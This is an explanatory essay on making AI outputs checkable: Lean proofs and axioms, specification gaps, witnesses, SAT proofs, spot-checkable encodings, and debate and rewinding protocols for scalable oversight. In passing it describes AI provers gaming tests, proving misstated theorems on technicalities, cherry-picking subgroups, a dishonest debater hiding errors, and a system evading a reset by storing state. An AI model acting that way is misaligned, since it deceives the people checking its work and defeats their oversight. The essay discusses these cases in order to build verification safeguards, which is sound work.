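# Requiring AI outputs in formally verifiable and spot-checkable formats

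## What a machine-checkable output contains

An AI system's output is machine-checkable when a simple, fixed program can test it and accept or reject it. The standard example is a formal proof, an argument in an artificial language that spells out every step, so that checking it requires applying a few rules but no mathematical insight. People have written formal proofs with the help of computers for decades, but slowly, and mostly for results that everyone already believed. AI systems now write them in bulk, which makes formal proofs a possible way to use the work of a system that people can't simply trust or fully follow. The proposal is to ask the system for a proof along with its work, whether the work is a theorem, a program or a plan.

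In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Nobody can referee that many papers in a month, few people are competent to judge more than a handful of them, and a wrong argument from a capable system reads much like a right one. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about proof software, 290 of the results came with formal code of some kind. A sign error has since invalidated three of the papers that had none.

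Computer scientists call the party that produces an output and its proof the *prover*, and the party that decides whether to accept the output the *verifier*. Here the prover is usually an AI system, and the verifier is a person or program, usually with far less ability or computing power. This arrangement can work because, for many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. Formal proofs are also much easier to check than to find. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, treats this difference as the basis of the whole field, since a language model can generate wild guesses if a machine can test each one with little computation and discard the bad ones.

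The testing is done by a *proof assistant*, a program that checks statements and proofs written in a formal language by people or AI systems. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are well-known examples. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, and a very small Lean file is enough to show what a prover must supply.

### A small theorem, part by part

The file below adapts an exercise from *Introduction to Lean*, a lecture from the same course. It proves that twice the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1).

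```lean
import Mathlib

def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => sumTo n + (n + 1)

theorem two_mul_sumTo (n : Nat) : 2 * sumTo n = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ m ih => rw [sumTo, Nat.mul_add, ih]; ring
```

The lines that begin with `def` define a function, `sumTo`, from natural numbers to natural numbers. `sumTo 0` is 0, and `sumTo (n + 1)` is `sumTo n` plus `n + 1`, so `sumTo 3` is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

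The text from `theorem` to `:=` names the claim and states that, for every natural number n, twice `sumTo n` equals n(n + 1). This line has no fixed meaning on its own, because it depends on the definition of `sumTo` and on Lean's definitions of natural numbers, addition and multiplication. The *formal statement* is therefore the claim together with all the definitions it depends on. These are short in this example, but for a research theorem they can run to thousands of lines.

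Everything after `:= by` is the proof. It consists of commands, which Lean's users call tactics, and it goes by induction. For n = 0 both sides compute to 0, and `rfl` (short for reflexivity) closes the case. For the other case the proof assumes the rule for some number m, under the name `ih`, and derives it for m + 1. The command `rw` rewrites the left-hand side, first by unfolding the definition of `sumTo`, then by multiplying out, then by using the assumption:

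2(sumTo m + (m + 1)) = 2 · sumTo m + 2(m + 1) = m(m + 1) + 2(m + 1).

What remains is to see that this equals (m + 1)(m + 2), which is plain algebra, and `ring` does it.

The first line imports *Mathlib*, the main human-reviewed library of formal mathematics for Lean, which provides the `ring` command. *Introduction to Lean* counts about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says it has over two million lines and covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate school. Without Mathlib, a prover would have to construct the real numbers before it could prove anything about them. If a claim uses only Mathlib's definitions, the verifier also has less to read, because experts have already reviewed those definitions.

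If someone replaced the whole proof with the word `sorry`, Lean would still process the file, with a warning. The word is a placeholder for a missing proof, and it has legitimate uses. A mathematician can sketch a long argument and fill the gaps later, and a verifier can send the prover a file containing only the statement and a `sorry` to specify exactly what needs proving. A `sorry` becomes a problem when it remains in the finished work. Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem once it has a proof, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, warns that these marks still appear if the `sorry` is in a lemma the theorem relies on.

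There is a command that finds it. `#print axioms two_mul_sumTo` lists every *axiom*, that is, every assumption without proof, on which the theorem rests, directly or through other theorems. An unfinished proof shows up there as `sorryAx`, an axiom that, in the words of Lean's *Axioms*, "can be used to prove anything". A finished proof of ordinary mathematics should show nothing beyond three standard axioms, which Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation*, a textbook chapter, explains at length:

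- `propext`: if two propositions imply each other, they are equal, so that either can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound`: if one forms a new type by lumping related objects together, such as all numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 7, then related objects become equal in the new type.
- `Classical.choice`: given that a type has at least one member, one may take a member, even with no method for computing it.

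Together they yield the rule that every proposition is either true or false. Few mathematicians would object to any of them. An unfamiliar name on the list is a reason for concern, because Lean lets anyone declare an axiom and does not test whether it is true. Someone could declare a false statement as an axiom and then validly prove from it that 2 = 5.

### How a program can accept or reject a proof

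Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and text, and a type checker rejects a program that supplies text where a function needs a number. It does this mechanically, without using any information about the program's purpose. Lean applies the same machinery to logic by treating each statement as a type whose values are the proofs of that statement. *Beyond Booleans* (Abramov, 2025) illustrates this for programmers with 2 + 2 = 4. Lean has one basic way to construct a value of an equality type, and it works only when the two sides are the same. It works for 2 + 2 = 4 because both sides compute to the same number, but the type 2 + 2 = 5 has no values. An implication, "if p then q", is the type of functions that turn any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of a claim about every n is also a function, which takes a number and returns a proof for that number. The induction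 above is such a function. It combines a proof for 0 with a way of getting from a proof for m to a proof for m + 1, so it can produce a proof for any n. *Propositions and Proofs*, in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, describes proving a statement p as producing an object t of type p, and checking the proof as checking that t has that type.

Lean runs the commands in the example to build such an object, in a much sparser language that few people would want to read. The *kernel*, the small program inside a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, then checks the object. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checker, describes the decisive operation. For each theorem, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement the object is supposed to prove. If the two agree under the rules of Lean's logic, the theorem passes.

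This arrangement suits an untrusted prover because the kernel checks only whether the proof object has the right type. The commands that produced the object may contain bugs, or a language model may have written them after a thousand failed attempts, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Neither that history nor any accompanying commentary affects the check. The kernel itself has to be correct, but it is small. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* puts Lean's kernel at around a couple of thousand lines.

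### Three questions behind the word "verified"

When somebody announces that a machine has verified a result, the announcement runs together three questions:

1. Does the formal statement mean what the person asking meant?
2. Does the proof establish that statement?
3. Is the checking program itself right?

The kernel checks only the proof, so a theorem can pass without meaning what it appears to mean. Suppose the prover in the example had replaced the definition of `sumTo` with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The line that begins with `theorem` would be unchanged. A short proof would exist, since n(n + 1) is always even, and the kernel would accept it. But the theorem would no longer be about adding up numbers. It would say only that halving an even number and then doubling it gives the number back. A reader who looked only at the theorem line and the check mark would not notice the change. In real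 deliveries, the mismatch can be more obvious. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Checking the proof is the part that machines do well, provided the verifier also looks at the list of axioms and runs the check carefully. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, meaning code that may exploit bugs or mislead the user, and recommends its strictest procedure for both.

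The checking program is software, and software has bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) documents a July 2026 fix for a kernel bug that a malicious program could have used to pass off a fake proof of any statement. The natural remedy is a second checker written by different programmers, but this doesn't help when the statement itself means the wrong thing, because the second checker will accept the same wrong statement.

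The *trusted base* is everything the verifier must assume is right for a successful check to mean what it appears to mean. For a Lean proof, it includes the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel, and the hardware and operating system on which the kernel runs. It also includes the definitions in the formal statement, which people often overlook. Mathlib definitions that appear in the claim are part of the trusted base, but Mathlib theorems are not, provided that the kernel has checked their proofs too. The purpose of requiring a checkable proof is to keep the AI system that wrote it outside the trusted base.

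Xena describes two common reactions to the OpenAI papers, and both confuse separate questions. Some people conclude that the papers with Lean code must be correct. But Lean checks only the proof, and for many of these papers nobody has yet compared the formal statement with the paper's claim. Others conclude that the code is worth very little, because of the kernel bug and because AI systems tend to game their tests. This is too pessimistic. A kernel bug is a reason to update the kernel and run a second one alongside it, and kernels are meant to withstand provers that game their tests.

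### Sampling a proof instead of reading all of it

Proofs by AI systems can be very long. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the mathematician behind Xena ran out of memory trying to compile it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. This gives some appeal to the second half of the proposal, that the verifier should read only a few randomly chosen places in the proof. If one step in a million is false, a reader who samples twenty steps of a proof in its usual form will almost certainly miss it. But the prover can first rewrite the proof in a redundant form, an *encoded proof*, in which a single false step shows up in most places. Theoretical computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that such encodings, called probabilistically checkable proofs, exist. If each random reading has at least an even chance of exposing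 a false proof, a *spot check* of twenty independent readings will miss it with a probability below one in a million.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much work full checking takes and how much work the encoding adds for the prover. A full check determines with certainty (given the trusted base) whether the proof is valid, while a spot check does so with a small chance of error. Neither checks whether the statement is right, so the version of `sumTo` that never adds anything up would pass both.

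## Deciding whether a task has a checkable form

It makes sense to require a proof only where there is something definite to prove. "Twice the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)" is definite enough. "This patient has pneumonia" is not, and many requests to AI systems mix the two. It is therefore better to sort single claims than whole requests. For each claim, the person who sets the requirement can go through these questions and stop at the first yes:

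1. Would one particular object, or one run of a calculation, settle the claim? If so, ask for that object, a *witness*, or for the calculation in a form that anyone can rerun.
2. Does the claim have an exact mathematical meaning, although nobody knows of a short witness? Ask for a formal proof.
3. Does the claim concern something in the world that people describe with a formal model, such as a set of equations? Ask for a proof about the model and, separately, for evidence that the model fits.
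4. Does the claim rest on observation or judgement, as with a diagnosis, a forecast or the quality of an essay? No agreed formal statement exists, so ask for whatever parts of the work a program can check.

### Claims that a witness settles

The factors 83 and 97 are a witness that 8,051 is not prime. Witnesses are usually the easiest evidence to check, and they can settle very deep questions. A recent example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn n complex numbers into n others by polynomial formulas. Each such map has a Jacobian determinant, which is itself a polynomial. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible everywhere, by another polynomial map. It had been open since 1939 (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*).

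In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that the conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. It is a map F of three variables, and its three output coordinates are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
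- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two facts about F refute the conjecture. Its Jacobian determinant is −2, and it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check the second fact by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, 1 + xy equals −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. The determinant is tedious to compute on paper, but a computer algebra program finds it immediately.

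The mathematician Terence Tao calls this an "extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Finding the map was far harder. Tao notes that the determinant of a map of this degree could have had degree 18, so all 1,329 of its non-constant coefficients had to cancel, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had checked the map in Isabelle by 20 July, the date they give for the announcement in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Gao's chronology dates a geometric explanation of why the map works to 23 July, so people could be sure of the result before they had that explanation.

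A witness settles exactly one claim, however. Gao's constructions give counterexamples in every dimension above two, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

### When nobody knows a short witness

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short witness. "Short" means that the witness's length and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Any assignment that does so is a witness. A "no" answer has no obvious equivalent. The prover could go through every assignment, but n variables have 2ⁿ of them. Nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, and most complexity theorists doubt it.

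The wording of a claim does not reliably show whether it has a short certificate. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number has one, even though "this number has no divisors other than 1 and itself" looks like a claim about absence. It is worth asking a specialist, or the prover, whether an indirect witness exists before settling for something longer.

For SAT, the longer thing has a standard form. SAT solvers, the programs that search for assignments, can record a failed search as a proof in a format called DRAT. Take a formula that consists of four conditions, or *clauses*:

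- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

A two-line proof shows that no assignment satisfies all four. The first line adds the clause "a". To test it, the checker assumes that a is false. The first condition then forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false, so a must be true. The second line adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The checker accepts it because the last two conditions contradict each other when a is true. In a longer proof, each line likewise adds or deletes a clause. An addition must never turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, so if the proof reaches the empty clause, the original formula had no solution.

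Checking of this kind takes no insight, but it can take a great deal of time. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) shows that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two parts so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The witness for 7,824 is a list that assigns each number to a part, and a computer can check it in a second. The DRAT proof that no such division exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

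To get the proof, they split the problem into a million cases and ran 800 processor cores for about two days, using some 35,000 hours of processor time. Checking the proof took about 16,000 more. The proof still filled 14 terabytes after compression, so they published a 68-gigabyte certificate. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and then check it.

Heule and colleagues can also explain the result in a few lines. They first put 2,520 in one part, which loses no generality because the parts are interchangeable. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are then in one part, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a forbidden triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot be put in either part. But the claim about every valid division is again a claim that no exception exists, and it too rests on computation.

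The verifier must also trust that the formula expresses the original question. The program that generated the formula is only 19 lines long, so a person can read it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports repeating the whole process with a formally verified checker. The proof grew to 389 terabytes and checking took 2,608 days of processor time, but the result still depends on the encoding being correct.

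In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the worst-case time for SAT is exponential (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Faster SAT algorithms could in principle give shorter proofs of unsatisfiability, because the record of a failed search is itself a proof. This algorithm makes no difference in practice, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The result also would not establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. If P equaled NP, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof.

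Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so a prover couldn't list them all, but their proofs can be tiny, like the three-line induction for `sumTo`. A logician might call a formal proof a witness too, since a program checks it. However, a witness for an NP question has a limit on its size, while the length of a proof is hard to predict. It is therefore sensible for a requirement to state in advance how large a proof the verifier can accept.

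### When the proof is about a model

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of moving water and air, can develop a singularity in finite time (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). This means that a flow can start smooth and its speed can then grow without limit at some point. Nobody expects this of the water in a pipe. The equations treat water as continuous, but water is made of molecules, so the equations stop describing it accurately at a small enough scale. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* accordingly presents the result as a fatal flaw in the equations. A proof about the equations is useful to an engineer working on the pipe only to the extent that the equations describe the water in it.

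The same holds for a program that provably meets a specification missing something its users need, and for a plan that provably works in a simplified model of the world. It helps to split such claims. "This bridge will carry 40 tonnes" becomes "in a model with these dimensions and steel strengths, no part exceeds its limit under 40 tonnes" and "the bridge matches the model". The prover can prove the first claim, but the second needs measurements, so the verifier can demand a list of every assumption with the measurement that supports it. The proof is still a large gain because it removes mistakes in the reasoning and lets experts spend their time on the list.

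### What to demand when judgement decides

A prover can introduce a symbol called `HasPneumonia` in Lean and prove theorems about it, but the medical content would have to enter through axioms. The proof would show only that the diagnosis follows from assumptions that a physician would still have to judge.

Even when an output can't be checked as a whole, a verifier can ask for parts that can. Calculations should come with their data, code and any random seeds, so that a rerun gives the same figures. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the cited document and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to no more than one. A forecast can include a date and an exact rule for deciding whether it came true. These checks rule out many errors and leave the human expert less to examine, though they don't establish that a diagnosis or forecast is right.

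It would be better still if a few random checks could cover the judgements themselves. Theorists have methods that let a weak verifier check an enormous computation with a few questions, but these methods first turn the computation into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas can also be evaluated at numbers such as 5 or 12, which are neither true nor false. The verifier deliberately asks about such numbers because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking a random point is likely to expose a false claim about the computation.

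Now suppose that one step is a radiologist's judgement of whether a scan shows a tumour. The scan is a string of zeros and ones, and the radiologist can give an answer for any real scan. But there is no answer for a "scan" whose first digit is 5, and no known formula for the radiologist that could supply one. Theorists treat such a step as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems about these methods, including the one behind spot-checkable proofs, are false once a computation may consult an arbitrary oracle. A neural network trained to imitate the radiologist would be a formula, but the proof would then be about the network, and someone would still have to find out how often it and the radiologist disagree.

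### Consulting the judge only a few times

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use a second AI system instead of algebra. System A carries out the task and writes down every step, including its prediction of each human judgement. System B looks for a mistake and points to one step. The human verifier checks only that step, and A loses if the step is wrong. In the simplest version, the number of judgements the human must make does not grow with the length of the task. The paper calls the method *doubly-efficient debate* because it limits computation for both the honest debater and the verifier. The debater needs little more than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the verifier needs far less.

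One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The reviewer collects studies, discards those with clear methodological flaws, and combines the rest with a standard statistical model. The last step is calculation, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement. Suppose A discards a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, raters look at that one study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

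Judging whether a step is "close enough" can take many ratings. The number depends on K, a measure of how far the final answer can shift when all the judgements shift slightly. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. Those constants were chosen to make a theorem provable, and a Lean version of the theorem uses different ones, but a "constant" number of judgements need not be small. The verifier has much less to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation with about a million logic gates, the verifier need read only 23 bits. Twenty of them give the location of the alleged mistake, and the other three give the output and the two inputs of that gate.

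A also has the heavier burden of writing out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. For software, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) observe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. It takes less work for A to break its claim into a few large sub-claims and go into detail only where B objects. But a dishonest A can then choose a set of sub-claims that must contain an error neither side can find. Their protocol addresses this by having B give a probability for each sub-claim and requiring A to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found and repaired a mistake in the first version of the main theorem. Even the repaired protocol rejects correct arguments that small changes in the sub-claims could overturn.

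*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this weakness into a rule that B wins outright by showing that A's argument is too sensitive. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and A asserts that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on A's list, don't support it. Each random pick from the list then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error, and ten picks find one about 94% of the time. If A instead asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error reverses the result, and B would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better than this one.

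All these protocols need a debater who is able and motivated to expose the other. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this assumption unrealistic and use a single prover, whose judgements the verifier spot-checks. This is impossible for computations in general, but it works if a small fraction of wrong judgements wouldn't change the result. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by resetting the AI system to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adjust its answers to match earlier ones. In their test, the verifier consulted the oracle a median of about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times for direct evaluation. However, the oracle was a small program that recognizes handwritten digits, not a person. The method also fails if the AI system can store information where the reset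 doesn't erase it.

For tasks that depend on judgement, this research suggests requiring the prover to reach its conclusion with a margin and to state how many individual judgements would have to change to overturn it. Anyone can require this without running a debate.

### Sorting a drug-trial analysis

Suppose a hospital gives an AI system the records of a trial and asks whether to switch its patients to a new blood-pressure drug. The answer will contain claims of every kind.

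| Claim in the answer | What settles it | What to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients received more than the permitted dose | A witness | The numbers of their records |
| Blood pressure fell by 4.2 points more on the new drug | A calculation | Data and code, for a rerun |
| The formula for the margin of error is correct if patients' results are independent | A formal proof | A proof that a proof assistant accepts |
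| That margin of error applies to this trial | The fit of a model | Each assumption, with evidence on matters such as why patients dropped out |
| The drug did not cause one patient's heart attack | Judgement | Passages from the medical record, and the opinions of physicians who don't know which drug the patient took |
| The hospital should switch | Judgement | The weight given to each benefit and side effect |

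"No patient received more than the permitted dose" would be just as easy to check as the claim in the first row. It is a claim that something does not exist, but the file is short enough for a program to read in full. Such claims need long proofs only when there are too many possibilities to go through.

The rerun confirms the figure of 4.2, but it can't reveal whether the system tried two hundred subgroups of patients and reported the most striking one. Li and colleagues mention this practice as one that is implicitly forbidden in research tasks. The hospital can make the rule explicit by fixing the analysis plan before the system sees the data and having a program compare the delivered code with the plan. It can also ask for the fragility index, which is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change before the difference between the drugs stopped being statistically significant.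 If the index is 1, the result's significance may depend on that one heart attack.

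## Writing the formal statement and checking that it says what was meant

Once a claim turns out to need a formal proof, somebody has to write it in a formal language. Any difference between what the formal statement says and what the person asking meant is a *specification gap*, and a single line has room for one. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. This is a slightly adapted version:

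```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The real theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. With a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides of the equation are 0, so the statement is false. The file still compiles because a `def` like this one only names a statement, and Lean checks that the statement is well formed without checking whether it is true.

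Requiring a and b to be positive repairs the statement. There is no need to require the same of c, because if c is 0, the left side is positive and the right side is 0, so the equation can't hold. Requiring only c to be positive is not enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Anyone who asks for a proof of the first version will at least notice that none arrives. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is worse, because the proof then passes every check. Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in a formal statement can let a prover establish it on a technicality, especially when an AI system also wrote the statement.

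### Common kinds of misstatement

Many errors come from using the wrong domain, as with Fermat. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists several that are specific to Lean. Lean gives every subtraction and division a value, so in the natural numbers (ℕ) it defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a plan never overspends and writes `0 ≤ budget - spent`, with both numbers in ℕ. This statement is true however much the plan spends. If both numbers are integers, it is true only when the plan stays within its budget.

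A second kind of error is a theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other. The theorem applies to nothing, and any conclusion follows from its hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an earlier version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem involved the smallest period N of a sequence, and the formal version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and every sequence stays the same when shifted by 0 places. No sequence could satisfy the condition, so a prover could derive whatever the problem asked for.

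A formal library can also define a term differently from ordinary usage. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI system translate into Lean the textbook claim that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook takes for granted that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib assigns the inverse 0 to every matrix that has none. This makes the Lean version false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets its conditions but does not contain the identity. Three mathematically trained reviewers graded the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

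Finally, a weaker theorem can appear under the name of a famous one. *APAP* is a Lean project about sets of whole numbers that contain no three evenly spaced members. The main theorem of the underlying paper bounds the size of every such set using a single constant c. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined a Lean version in which "there is a c" comes after the set and its range, so c may differ from set to set. That makes the bound far weaker, although the two versions contain nearly the same symbols. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives a cruder example. For a problem whose answer is 129, an AI system stated and proved that there is a number n greater than 125 with n = 129.

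### How much there is to read

If all the terms are in Mathlib, a mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the original in a few minutes. Otherwise, the statement comes with its own definitions, and somebody has to read those too. Xena gives two extreme cases.

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared collection of formal statements. In May 2026 it had 2,615 statements, of which 1,029 were open conjectures. One proposed addition is a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, which relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib.

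The other case is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of all finite groups. It lists them as some infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. About 5,600 of those lines define the terms that determine what the theorem means, including all the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

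He considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If one of the sporadic groups had a wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof of it could exist. But if a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would be no evidence against the mistake. Nobody has proved the Hodge conjecture, so its formal statement lacks even this support.

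A reader who gets through the long definitions can still find that the theorem in question is absent. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers of October 2026 fell into 372 groups and came from about 4,000 problems given to the model. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, offered Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised more. It did not say that each formalization covered its paper's main theorem, and in around 38 cases the code omits that theorem. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published while some of the formalizations were still incomplete.

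Paper 194 in the release is one of these. It claims to prove, without restriction, Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself, but a reader who took "with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked Lech's conjecture would be mistaken.

### Faithful to the statement or to the argument

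*Autoformalization* is the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by an AI system. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that the word covers two tasks. In the first, a correct formal statement already exists, and the system has to produce any formal proof of it, using a written proof as a guide. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, lemmas and arguments, without changing its meaning. If Lean accepts the result, the first task is done, but the second may not be, because the translation may have changed the meaning.

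Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas the polynomial is 1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument as a Lean proof. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a supposed translation of a wrong argument. The procedure encourages this, because a system that revises its attempt until Lean accepts it can succeed by replacing a faulty step with a correct one.

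They then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean code that came with it. One lemma in the written proof concerns a function F on a two-dimensional surface and the solution of a simple differential equation with F on the right-hand side. To bound the first m derivatives of the solution, the lemma requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on m + 5.

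The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves of different frequencies k, and solving the equation can multiply a wave by a factor as large as its frequency. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like 1/|k|³, fast enough for the sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof uses a fifth derivative to make them shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so its lemma assumes more and is therefore weaker. The Lean code also differs from the paper in a bound involving the fluid's pressure and in how it proves that bound. The paper cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof needs only a more elementary fact.

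Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they say the Lean code does show that the theorem is correct. The extra derivative in the lemma does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can develop a singularity, because the formal proof reaches the same conclusion with the weaker lemma. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere, or to learn from the written proof, still needs a referee to check it.

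They also argue that no AI system can solve the second task in general. Take a polynomial p in the variables n and x₁, …, xₖ. A textbook might define N as the least n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, set r = 1/(N + 1), and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. For polynomials with nine or more x-variables, deciding in every case whether N exists is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

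Lean may not reveal the problem. With p = x₁ + x₂ − n, x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore compiles with N = 0 and r = 1, and proves the identity for a number that the text left undefined.

The theorem assumes a translator that must answer for every polynomial and may never be wrong, with "this cannot be translated" as its only alternative to a faithful translation. The theorem does not apply to a system that may also answer "I don't know", or to a reviewer who needs to settle only the definitions in one paper. The example still suggests a useful requirement. Whenever a definition picks out "the least" or "the unique" object, the prover should also supply a proof that such an object exists.

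Ordinary mistranslation is a more pressing problem than undecidability. In spring 2026, Meta reported that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote experienced Lean users, one of whom looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized and could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. The project had checked its translations for meaning, but mainly with other AI systems. *M2F* (2026), which describes another system for formalizing textbooks, lets AI reviewers help with sorting but accepts a statement as faithful only after a human expert has compared it with the source. The paper's reason is that a reviewing model can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statement.

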